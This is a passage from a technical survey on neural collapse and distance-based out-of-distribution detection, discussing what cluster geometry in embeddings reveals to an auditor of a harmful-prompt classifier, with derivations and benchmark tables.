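Here $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the embeddings around their class centroids, and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the centroids around $\mu_G$. The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when a matrix has none. The value approaches zero as the spread within classes shrinks relative to the distances between them.

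The third property keeps softmax proxies from sitting to one side of their clusters, as they otherwise can. The fourth means that in a collapsed network, labelling inputs by their nearest centroid gives the same answers as the classifier, so auditors cannot treat agreement between the two as independent evidence that either is right.

### The angle between class centres

The angle follows from a short calculation. If all classes have the same number of examples, $\mu_G$ is the average of the centroids, so the vectors $m_k$ add up to zero. Suppose each has length $r$ and each pair has cosine $c$. Expanding the squared length of the sum gives $K$ terms of $r^2$ and $K(K-1)$ terms of $r^2c$:

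$$0 = \Big\|\sum_k m_k\Big\|^2 = Kr^2 + K(K-1)\,r^2c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

No arrangement can spread the classes more widely. The squared length of the sum of $K$ vectors is never negative, so if the vectors have equal length, the average cosine between pairs of them can't fall below $-1/(K-1)$.

| Classes | Cosine between centres | Angle | Distance, if the centres have length 1 |
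|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° | 2.00 |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° | 1.49 |
| 100 | −0.010 | 90.6° | 1.42 |

Three centres form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The general shape is a regular simplex, and the vectors from its middle to its corners form a simplex equiangular tight frame. "Equiangular" means the angle between any two vectors is the same, and "tight frame" means the vectors evenly cover all the directions they span.

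With only two classes, an auditor can't learn anything from the angle. If there are equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, $\mu_G$ lies halfway between the two centroids, so $m_1 = -m_2$ and the angle is 180° for any encoder, even an untrained one, unless the centroids coincide. The auditor can still learn something from how tight the clusters are relative to the gap between them.

With more classes, the auditor has to subtract $\mu_G$ before measuring angles. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* that a standard ResNet, a common design of image network, ends by replacing negative numbers with zero. Its embeddings therefore have no negative coordinates, and no two can be more than 90° apart. For example, three class centroids at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are 90° apart, but once their average is subtracted they are 120°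 apart and form an exact simplex, as CAC's anchors also do.

### When the conditions fail

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions for neural collapse and explains how language models violate all of them. A language model classifies a piece of text by predicting the next token, so each token in its vocabulary is a class. The embedding is the vector that the model computes from the preceding text. Wu and Papyan trained small models on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories.

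| Condition | If it fails | In the language models |
|---|---|---|
| At most one more class than there are dimensions | The centres cannot all be equally far apart | 29,233 classes in 64 to 1,024 dimensions |
| Equal class sizes | The weight vectors of rare classes may merge | About 16,000 examples per token on average, with a standard deviation above 32,000 |
| Near-identical inputs have the same label | Zero training error is out of reach | A comma follows the opening "Once upon a time" only three-quarters of the time |
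| Training continues past zero error | Spread remains within the classes | 1 to 10 passes through the data |

Geometry limits how many classes can be equally far apart. Three equally distant points need a plane, and four need three dimensions. If four classes have to share a plane, the most even arrangement on a circle is a square, where each class is 90° from two others and 180° from the third. Some classes are then closer together than others, and the inputs may influence which ones. Graf and colleagues note that the best arrangements are much harder to find when the classes can't all be equally far apart. In the related problem of spreading electric charges over an ordinary sphere, mathematicians know the solution only for 2 to 6 charges and for 12.

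Some kinds of attack are much rarer than others in safety data, so the effects of unequal class sizes matter. Wu and Papyan describe earlier theoretical work on "minority collapse", in which the weight vectors of the rare classes move closer together and, past a certain degree of imbalance, coincide. Ten rare attack types could then share one direction despite having separate labels. One remedy in that literature is to fix the weight vectors in a simplex before training, much as CAC fixes its anchors.

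Inconsistent labels occur in safety data too. If one annotator calls a prompt harmful and another calls it harmless, the encoder still gives the prompt a single embedding, which can't lie at both class centres.

As the language models grew and trained for longer, their classes became tighter and the class centres spread more evenly over a sphere, though the centres could not form a simplex. The centres and weight vectors did not become better aligned overall. These models had at most 205 million parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots, so the results show a tendency rather than the state of a deployed system. Even complete collapse would group texts by their next token, so a recipe and a threat would share a cluster if both continued with "the".

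### Embeddings as free variables

The usual explanation for why training produces a simplex starts from the observation that a very large network can place its training examples almost anywhere in embedding space. Theorists therefore leave out the network and optimise each embedding directly, as if it were a parameter. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) is one of the papers that introduced this simplification. The embeddings need some limit on their length, because otherwise the loss could keep falling as they grew.

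Suppose embeddings have length at most $\rho$, weight vectors have length at most $r$, and there are no offsets. For an example with embedding $z$ and label $y$, softmax cross-entropy is

$$L = \log\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq y} e^{(w_k-w_y)\cdot z}\Big)$$

The exponential function curves upwards, so for a given average score among the rival classes, the sum is smallest when all the rivals score the same. Writing $\bar w$ for the average weight vector, this gives

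$$L \;\ge\; \log\Big(1+(K-1)\,e^{-\frac{K}{K-1}(w_y-\bar w)\cdot z}\Big)$$

The right-hand side is lowest when $z$ has its full length and points along $w_y - \bar w$. That is a single position, and it is the best one for every example of class $y$, so the whole class goes to one point. With balanced classes, the best weight vectors have full length and average to zero. Each embedding then points along its own class's weight vector, and because the rivals must all score the same, every $w_k$ with $k \neq y$ makes the same angle with $w_y$. The scores can only add up to zero if the cosine of that angle is $-1/(K-1)$. The lowest possible loss is

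$$\log\Big(1+(K-1)\,e^{-\frac{K\rho r}{K-1}}\Big)$$

Graf and colleagues prove that only a simplex reaches this minimum. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) replaces the length limits with weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, and shows that gradient descent does not get stuck in any other arrangement, because wherever else the gradient vanishes, there is still a direction in which the loss falls.

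This argument does not use the inputs $x_i$. If an engineer swapped the labels of a violent request and a request for a recipe, the two embeddings would swap places and the overall arrangement would stay the same. However, the argument covers only the training examples. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* acknowledges that a model of this kind cannot generalise to a test set, because it defines no embedding for a new input. A real encoder computes every embedding with the same weights, which makes it easier to place similar inputs together.

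Different losses can lead to the same shape. Supervised contrastive loss has no proxies or weight vectors, and applies the pulls and pushes of contrastive loss across a whole batch. Graf and colleagues prove that with normalised embeddings, balanced classes and enough dimensions, its minimum is also a simplex with each class at one corner. This is less obvious than for cross-entropy, because the best arrangement for a single batch depends on how many examples of each class it contains. When they trained a ResNet on photographs with each loss, contrastive loss produced tighter classes and angles closer to the ideal.

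### Shuffled labels

Experiments support the prediction about meaningless labels. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* reports that neural collapse still occurred in training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, when the labels were completely random.

Compactness and dispersion on the training examples therefore give an auditor no evidence that the clusters carry meaning. If someone shuffled the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among a thousand prompts, an encoder large enough to memorise them could still produce two tight, distant clusters. Testing the encoder on new prompts would reveal the problem, because it could do no better than chance at placing them in the cluster that matched their labels. But new prompts from the same sources would not reveal that labels follow vocabulary instead of intent.

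Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, made the CIFAR-10 labels partly random by splitting each of the ten classes into two at random, so that half the cats had one label and half had another. Early in training, the embeddings formed ten clusters, which matched the real classes. Later they formed 20, one for each label. The two halves of a real class still ended up closer to each other than to other classes, which the free-variable argument does not predict. The images therefore still affected the distances between clusters.

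The choice of loss affects how easily a network fits bad labels. Graf and colleagues replaced a growing share of labels with random ones and counted the training steps needed to reach zero error. With cross-entropy, the number of steps rose roughly in proportion to the share of random labels. With supervised contrastive loss it rose much faster, and on CIFAR-10 the network never reached zero error once more than 80% of the labels were random. They attribute the difference to the way supervised contrastive loss compares examples with each other, so that each wrong label creates conflicts with many others in the batch, while cross-entropy treats it as a single error. Unusually slow training can therefore be a sign of bad labels, but an auditor can only see it with access to the training run as well as the embeddings.

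### What full collapse erases

If an encoder with the labels "violence", "fraud", "recipes" and "spreadsheets" collapses fully, violence is exactly as far from fraud as from recipes, as with CAC's anchors. An auditor therefore can't tell from the distances whether the encoder represents the two harmful classes as related. Papyan and colleagues likewise conclude that, by symmetry, the classifier is no more likely to confuse one pair of classes than another.

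If the only labels are "harmful" and "harmless", more information is lost. Requests about assault, tax fraud and malware all have the same embedding, so nobody could recover the type of harm from it. The nearest neighbour of a request about assault is equally likely to be any other harmful example. A company that wanted to send violent threats to one team and fraud to another would need a different encoder or more labels.

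Papyan and colleagues list better interpretability as a benefit of neural collapse. Collapse does make the classifier's final step easy to describe, because the network picks the nearest of $K$ points. But the encoder determines each input's position, and a simpler final step doesn't make it easier to see why an input ends up where it does.

### Structure that remains in real networks

Training stops after a finite time, so a real class never shrinks to an exact point, and the small differences that remain can hold information. For example, harmless prompts might sit near (−1, 0), requests about assault near (1, 0.01) and requests about fraud near (1, −0.01), with each group scattered by about 0.001. The two harmful groups are 0.02 apart and about 2 from the harmless one, so they look like a single point on an ordinary plot. But the gap between them is 20 times the scatter within each group,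 so an auditor who zoomed in could easily separate them.

Yang and colleagues found this kind of structure in trained networks. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet on only the five merged labels. The standard measures showed neural collapse into five clusters, but the embeddings inside each cluster formed two groups that corresponded to the original classes. These groups were still present after 1,000 passes through the data.

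To find out how much information was left, the experimenters used a clustering algorithm to find two groups within each merged class, then trained a linear classifier on the embeddings with these groups as labels. The classifier identified the original ten classes in new images with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. They used the original labels only to match the groups to class names. The clustering worked on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings. Such maps can create groups that aren't in the embeddings, but the accuracy on new images shows that these groups were real.

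That test was easy because an airplane and a dog have little in common. The subclasses of "harmful" are likely to resemble each other more. Yang and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, using its 20 official groups of related classes as the labels. Within one group of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles blended together but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also blended. When Yang and colleagues formed the 20 groups at random instead, the subclasses separated much better.

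By analogy, an encoder trained only on "harmful" and "harmless" might keep assault apart from tax fraud but blend assault with threats of assault. How much structure survives also depends on the network and how it is trained. Yang and colleagues found subclasses in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older network, and some training settings preserved them better than others. An auditor therefore has to test each encoder for subclasses, for example by labelling some harmful prompts by type and training a linear classifier to predict the type of new ones.

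### Compression and new classes

A safety filter is exposed to kinds of attack that were not in its training data. An encoder that compresses each training class tightly may discard the features that would distinguish these new kinds of attack.

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared nine losses on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained eight networks with each loss, froze them, and trained linear classifiers on the networks' embeddings to recognise the classes of eight other datasets. The table gives the accuracy for four of the losses and three of the datasets. Cosine softmax is the normalised softmax loss with an added offset for each class. Label smoothing trains the network to have slightly less than full confidence in the correct class.

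| Loss | ImageNet | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Cosine softmax was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than ordinary softmax on ImageNet but 23.6 points less accurate on cars. All the losses that improved ImageNet accuracy also separated the ImageNet classes more, apparently by reducing the variation within each class. That variation was useful for the other datasets. Accuracy fell much less on pets, and label smoothing even improved it there, so the effect depends on what the new task requires. Cosine softmax also reduced accuracy on cars, from 28.9% to 19.0%, when each image was classified by its nearest neighbours, a method that relies directly on distances.

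The nine losses differ in more ways than compression, so this comparison alone can't prove that compression caused the damage. *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (2020) tests this more directly by modifying losses that compare examples so that training sometimes pushes apart examples of the same class. The embeddings then varied in more directions, and retrieval improved for images from classes absent from training. Encouraging more compression seemed to make retrieval worse. In a constructed example, the training data contained every feature needed to separate the new classes, but a model trained the ordinary way didn't use those features because it could predict the training labels without them.

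These results are compatible with the better generalisation reported by Papyan and colleagues, whose accuracy measurements used new images of the classes the network had learned. That accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points between the point of zero training error and the end of training, though for DenseNet on ImageNet it fell from 65.0% to 62.4%. Studies also disagree about how far collapse extends beyond the training set. Yang and colleagues cite Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), who concluded that it occurs only on the training data, and Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), who found that it carries over to test images and to new classes.

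All of these experiments used images, so they don't show how much a filter for harmful prompts would lose. Kornblith and colleagues found that the choice of loss mainly changed the last few layers, while earlier layers were very similar across losses. When they retrained the whole network on each new dataset instead of freezing it, average accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4% for every loss. If the final embeddings of a safety encoder no longer distinguish one kind of harm from another, an auditor might check an earlier layer, which may still do so.

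## Does distance from the learned clusters reveal unfamiliar inputs?

Distance from the learned clusters reveals many inputs that look very different from the training data, but it often misses new classes that resemble the known ones. A detector can measure distance only along the features that the embedding contains. Nearly all the evidence comes from images.

### Three distance scores

To reject unfamiliar inputs, an engineer needs a score that turns each embedding into one number, and a threshold above which the detector rejects the input. The simplest score is the distance to the nearest class centre:

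$$\min_k \|z - c_k\|$$

Here $c_k$ may be an anchor, a proxy or a centroid. This score treats all directions alike, although a cluster may be long in one direction and thin in another. The Mahalanobis distance takes the shape of the clusters into account:

$$\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k)$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centroid of class $k$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training embeddings around their centroids, usually pooled over all classes. (This is the squared distance, which puts inputs in the same order.) Suppose the embeddings vary around their centroid with a variance of 4 horizontally and 0.04 vertically. An input 2 units to the right of the centroid scores $2^2/4 = 1$, and an input 1 unit above it scores $1^2/0.04 = 25$. The second input is closer in the ordinary sense, but it is much more unusual for this cluster.

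The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) score measures an input's distance to the $k$-th closest training example instead of to a class centre. Suppose half the examples of a class lie near (−1, 0) and half near (1, 0). An input at (0, 0) is at distance 0 from the class centre, but about 1 unit from the closest training example. With $k = 1$, a single stray training example would make the area around it look familiar, so engineers choose a larger $k$. The detector has to store the training embeddings.

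### CAC's rejection score

CAC, the loss with fixed anchors, has its own score. Miller and colleagues multiply the distance to each class centre by a term that measures how ambiguous the choice of class is:

$$\gamma_i = d_i\left(1 - \frac{e^{-d_i}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k}}\right)$$

The fraction is the softmin of the distances, and it is close to 1 for a centre much nearer than the others. The detector rejects the input if the smallest $\gamma_i$ is above the threshold, and otherwise assigns the input to the class with that $\gamma_i$. The table gives the scores of four embeddings when each of three classes has its anchor at 10 on its own axis.

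| Embedding | Distance to nearest anchor | 1 − softmin | Rejection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 |
| (4, 4, 1) | 7.28 | 0.51 | 3.70 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 10.00 | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| (30, 0, 0) | 20.00 | 0.00002 | 0.0004 |

The embedding at (9, 1, 0) is close to one anchor and far from the other two, so its score is almost zero. The embedding at (4, 4, 1) is equally far from two anchors, so the softmin gives each slightly less than half the weight, and the score is about half the distance to either anchor.

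Miller and colleagues state that an input needs both a short distance and a high softmin to get a low score, but the score is a product, so it is low whenever either factor is small enough. The embedding in the last row, (30, 0, 0), is 20 units from its anchor, twice as far as the origin is, but the detector would accept it as a typical member of the first class. A detector using only the distance to the nearest anchor would reject it, so an auditor of a CAC model should check both the score and that distance.

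### How well CAC rejects new classes

Miller and colleagues tested CAC on six open-set benchmarks, in which a network has to classify images of known classes and reject images of unknown ones. The table gives the average AUROC over five random choices of known and unknown classes for each benchmark. "Softmax confidence" scores each image by the highest softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. GFROR does not use distance, and its training includes reconstructing images and a self-supervised task.

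| Benchmark | Known classes | Unknown classes | Softmax confidence | GFROR | CAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6 | 4 | 0.978 | – | 0.991 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6 | 4 | 0.886 | 0.935 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 0.677 | 0.807 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 vehicles | 10 animals | 0.816 | 0.928 | 0.877 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 vehicles | 50 animals | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.870 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 0.577 | 0.608 | 0.760 |

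CAC did better than softmax confidence on every benchmark, and better than three earlier methods that measured distance in networks trained with cross-entropy. GFROR beat CAC on the three CIFAR benchmarks. Miller and colleagues suggest that with only four known classes, CAC has too little data to learn features that keep unknown classes out of the regions occupied by known classes.

The results are less favourable at strict thresholds. A separate test used a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with part of CIFAR-100 as the unknown images. When the threshold let through 10% of the unknown images, the network accepted and correctly classified 73.8% of the known ones. When it let through 1%, that figure fell to 32.5%.

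The evidence that fixed anchors work better than learned centres is modest. With CAC, fixing the centres raised the AUROC from 0.791 to 0.803 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.764 to 0.772 on TinyImageNet, made no difference on MNIST, and lowered it from 0.946 to 0.942 on SVHN. These differences are smaller than the variation between class splits, which was about 0.03 on CIFAR-10. Fixing the centres helped center loss more, improving the AUROC on all six benchmarks and raising it from 0.738 to 0.765 on TinyImageNet. For both losses, the advantage of fixed centres grew with the number of known classes.

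### CIDER and Proxy Anchor

CAC's anchors are far apart from the start. CIDER, which Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) introduced in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, instead pushes the class centres apart during training. The embeddings $z_i$ have length 1, and the prototype $\mu_k$ of each class is a running average of its embeddings, normalised to length 1. The compactness loss $L_{\text{comp}}$, which draws examples towards their own prototype, is the normalised softmax loss with scale $1/\tau$ and with these prototypes in place of proxies. The dispersion loss over $K$ classes uses only the prototypes:

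$$L_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\Big(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\mu_i\cdot\mu_j/\tau)\Big)$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, as in the experiments, close pairs of prototypes dominate this loss. Suppose there are 100 classes, and one prototype is at right angles to 98 of the others but has a cosine of 0.5 with the last. That neighbour contributes $e^5 \approx 148$ to the inner sum, more than the other 98 together. Given enough dimensions, the dispersion loss is lowest when the prototypes form the simplex of neural collapse. The full loss is $L_{\text{dis}} + 2L_{\text{comp}}$.

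Pushing classes apart is meant to make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, since these often land between known clusters. If cats and dogs are 60° apart, a fox midway between them is 30° from each. Moving the two clusters to 90° apart puts the fox 45° from each, provided it stays in the middle.

Ming and colleagues measured these angles on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how much farther OOD images were from their nearest prototype than familiar images were, averaged over five OOD datasets.

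| Training loss | Angle between class prototypes | Angle from an image to its own prototype | Extra angle for OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
| Supervised contrastive | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

The three columns improve together, but not in proportion. Supervised contrastive loss moved the prototypes 8° further apart than cross-entropy did and tightened the clusters by 2.5°, but it increased the separation of OOD images from the clusters by almost 18°. An auditor who measured only compactness and dispersion on the known classes could not have predicted so large a gain.

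In the main comparison, the networks were trained on CIFAR-100, and five other image collections served as OOD inputs. The table lists FPR95 values, where lower is better. KNN+ combines supervised contrastive loss with the k-NN score.

| OOD images | Softmax confidence | Proxy Anchor | KNN+ | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 78.9% | 87.2% | 39.2% | 23.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 83.5% | 37.2% | 49.0% | 16.2% |
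| Textures | 86.5% | 65.6% | 57.2% | 43.9% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 84.6% | 70.0% | 75.0% | 71.7% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 84.4% | 70.1% | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| Average | 83.1% | 66.0% | 60.2% | 46.9% |

CIDER has the best average, but Proxy Anchor did better on iSUN and Places365. On SVHN, Proxy Anchor was worse than softmax confidence. Ming and colleagues note that Proxy Anchor has no term that pushes proxies apart, which they consider crucial for OOD detection. Their own results are more mixed. Adding CIDER's dispersion loss to its compactness loss raised the AUROC on LSUN from 0.858 to 0.963, but lowered it on Places365 from 0.796 to 0.734 and on iSUN from 0.845 to 0.830. All three datasets contain scenes, so the subject of the images does not explain why the dispersion loss helped on one and hurt on the others.

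The size of CIDER's lead over KNN+ also depends on the measure. Its average FPR95 is 13.3 points lower, but its average AUROC is only slightly higher, at 0.877 against 0.861.

### Near and far inputs on a 2026 benchmark

Researchers call an OOD input "near" if it resembles the known classes and "far" if it is clearly different, though the boundary between them is not sharp. For a network trained on animals, an unfamiliar breed of dog is near and a photograph of gravel is far.

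*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds a very hard set of near inputs from mistakes in ImageNet. Some images in ImageNet's validation set show none of its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, that was labelled "electric ray". Annotators checked each candidate and kept 655 images from 522 new classes. Other benchmarks take their OOD images from outside ImageNet, so a detector may succeed by picking up differences in collection methods, whereas these 655 images came through the same process as the familiar ones.

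They tested 21 scores on eight networks. The table gives the FPR95 of the best score in each case for ResNet50, an older network trained only on ImageNet, and EVA02-L, a larger network first trained on much more varied data. Picking the best score after seeing the results makes the detectors look better than they would in practice, because an operator would have to choose a score in advance.

| OOD images | Type | ResNet50 | EVA02-L |
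|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | Far | 31.4% | 1.2% |
| Textures | Far | 33.7% | 21.2% |
| Places | Far | 64.9% | 25.3% |
| NINCO | Near | 59.4% | 16.9% |
| SSB hard | Near | 73.1% | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near | 80.2% | 65.0% |

Larger networks with more varied training have made far inputs much easier to detect. Some of the remaining errors come from the benchmarks, because many supposedly unfamiliar images contain an ImageNet object. On small samples with these images removed by hand, EVA02-L's error fell to 9.2% for Places and 9.7% for Textures, but only to 24.0% for SSB hard. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, even the best combination of network and score accepted 64.4% of the new classes. This set consists of images that had already misled human annotators, so it tests detectors on the hardest cases rather than on a typical new class.

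On this set, variants of the Mahalanobis distance had the lowest FPR95 for six of the eight networks, but by small margins. With EVA02-L, the best variant accepted 65.0% of the new images, compared with 67.9% for the cosine to the nearest class average, 70.5% for softmax confidence and 75.3% for the k-NN score. How a score is calculated can matter more than which score is used. With DINOv3, another large network, the plain Mahalanobis distance accepted 93.0%. Normalising the embeddings and subtracting the distance to one broad cluster fitted to all the training data reduced this to 64.4%.

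The ranking changes with the network and the data. In *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026), which used a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, plain Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.679, compared with 0.897 for the k-NN score.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested only scores that work with existing classifiers. This excluded CAC, CIDER and Proxy Anchor, which need their own training, so the benchmark does not show whether their earlier advantages would hold for large modern networks or for such similar classes.

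### Feature collapse and input distances

Feature collapse occurs when an encoder maps unfamiliar inputs to the same region as familiar ones. Suppose an image has two features: $x_1$ is 1 for animals and 0 for vehicles, and $x_2$ is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A network trained to separate cats from trucks needs only $x_1$, so it may learn $f(x) = x_1$. Cats at (1, 1) and dogs at (1, −1) then have the same embedding, and no score computed from that embedding can distinguish them. The network that Li and colleagues tested on pictures of dogs failed in much the same way. Neural collapse, by contrast, concerns how training examples of known classes cluster, and it can occur whether or not unfamiliar inputs fall in those clusters.

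One family of remedies tries to preserve distances between inputs. The aim is an encoder for which, with constants $0 < a \le b$,

$$a\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|f(x)-f(x')\| \;\le\; b\,\|x-x'\|$$

The left-hand inequality rules out feature collapse, because two different inputs can't share an embedding. The right-hand inequality stops a tiny change in the input from moving the embedding a long way. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) scores inputs by their closeness to class centroids. It encourages both properties with a training penalty when the output responds too strongly or too weakly to small input changes.

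A later method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), relies on residual layers, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input. If $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $c < 1$, the triangle inequality gives

$$(1-c)\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|x+g(x)-x'-g(x')\| \;\le\; (1+c)\|x-x'\|$$

With $c = 0.5$, one layer preserves at least half of every distance. Across ten such layers, the guaranteed minimum falls to less than a thousandth of the original distance, although the actual shrinkage may be much smaller.

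Other limits remain for any choice of $c$. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, so if its embedding has only 512, no continuous encoder can satisfy the left-hand inequality for every possible pair of images. Distances between inputs may also have little to do with meaning. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change more of its pixel values than replacing a small object in it. For text, preserving differences between inputs would largely mean preserving differences in wording, which may not reflect differences in intent.

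Another approach recovers features to which the classifier gives little weight. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, argue that small weights in a trained network suppress information that could reveal a new class. Their method combines the features from before and after the weights reduce them, and they report clear improvements across several network designs. The method cannot recover anything that earlier layers have discarded.

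### Does neural collapse help detection?

Neural collapse could make unfamiliar inputs easier or harder to detect. Small deviations are easier to notice when clusters are tight, but the compression may remove the features that would cause an unfamiliar input to deviate.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that stronger collapse goes with better detection. The experimenters compared the output of an encoder with the output of a projector, an extra block on top that shows stronger collapse. In a small network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the average detection error over eight datasets was 83.2% at the projector and 90.9% at the encoder. Without one of those datasets, CIFAR-100, the gap falls from 7.7 to 3.7 points. The encoder did better when the experimenters reused the embeddings to classify the new datasets, with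 an error of 52.6% compared with 63.5% at the projector. Kornblith and colleagues likewise found that losses that compressed classes more gave less reusable features.

Ray reaches the opposite conclusion about detection. Adding center loss, which makes clusters tighter, lowered his method's average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. He suggests that very tight clusters distort the covariance used by the Mahalanobis distance. Dividing by a nearly zero variance in some direction does turn tiny deviations into huge scores. However, the comparison used one training run per version, and results for the version with center loss varied by about 0.009 across five runs. His final score also came from a small network trained partly on SVHN images, and other SVHN images formed one of the three test sets.

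Earlier work does not settle this. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites Haas and colleagues (2022) for the claim that representations close to neural collapse make OOD inputs harder to separate, and that normalising embeddings partly corrects this. Ray cites the same study for the claim that normalisation brings on neural collapse early and improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* also describes a detector that relies on collapse. The detector subtracts the overall average from an embedding, measures how well the result lines up with the weight vector of the predicted class, and adds a term for the embedding's length.

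The degree of collapse is therefore a poor substitute for a direct test. An auditor can run such a test by leaving some classes out of training and measuring whether the detector rejects inputs from them.

### Unusual features and unfamiliar classes

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach. A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, but the operator wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, the answer depends on the ratio

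$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{in-distribution})}$$

and the training data only provide information about the denominator.

In one of their one-dimensional examples, familiar inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The ratio of the OOD density to the familiar density at $x$ is then $e^{2x-2}$. Inputs at 3 and −3 are equally far from the familiar mean, so they get the same distance score. But an input at 3 is about 55 times as likely under the OOD curve, while an input at −3 is about 3,000 times as likely under the familiar one. Without knowing where the OOD inputs lie, nobody could tell that only inputs on one side should be flagged.

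In real networks, Li and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. One is that the embedding sometimes lacks the features that separate OOD inputs from familiar ones. To estimate how often this happens, they trained a linear classifier on embeddings of both kinds and tested it on new ones. They treat its errors as irreducible because, unlike a real detector, it was trained on OOD examples. For DINOv2, a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's error was more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD benchmark.

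A distance score can separate some inputs that a linear classifier can't, so "irreducible" is too strong. For example, if familiar inputs lie near 0 and equal numbers of OOD inputs lie near −1 and 1, no linear boundary separates the two groups well, but distance from 0 separates them perfectly.

The other source of error is irrelevant features, which add noise to the distance. Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the embeddings of familiar and OOD inputs together to find the directions in which they varied most. Keeping only the best number of these directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped detect one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer couldn't choose them without knowing which OOD inputs the model would receive.

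The familiarity hypothesis of Dietterich and Guyer (2022) is an earlier form of the objection. As *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes it, detectors respond mainly to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A strange object photographed beside a truck might then be accepted as a truck. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) similarly concludes that an anomaly detector that uses only familiar features will keep missing what is new about an input if the encoder doesn't represent it.

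### Replies to the objection

Distance-based detectors sometimes appear to fail because the test is faulty. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) investigates a detector for unfamiliar documents that had an AUROC of only 0.326. The benchmark treated memos as unfamiliar, but the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them. When Balachandran removed memos from both the training and reference data and retrained, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937. He suggests suspecting such a leak when a classifier trained with labels separates the supposedly unfamiliar class almost perfectly but every distance-based detector does poorly. In controlled tests with images, this pattern appeared in 18 of 20 settings with deliberate leaks and 1 of 32 settings without them.

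The corrected tests also support part of the objection. In 19 clean settings, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar class separated it with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data matched it. In one of the hardest cases, the unfamiliar class was messages about Macintosh hardware in a collection of newsgroup posts. The classifier reached 0.882, while the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, close to chance.

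Engineers can try to prepare a classifier for unfamiliar inputs by training it on examples of them. One way is to put these examples in an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It learned to reject bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. They also tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about a set of OOD examples. This improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on altered examples of known classes by more than 10%.

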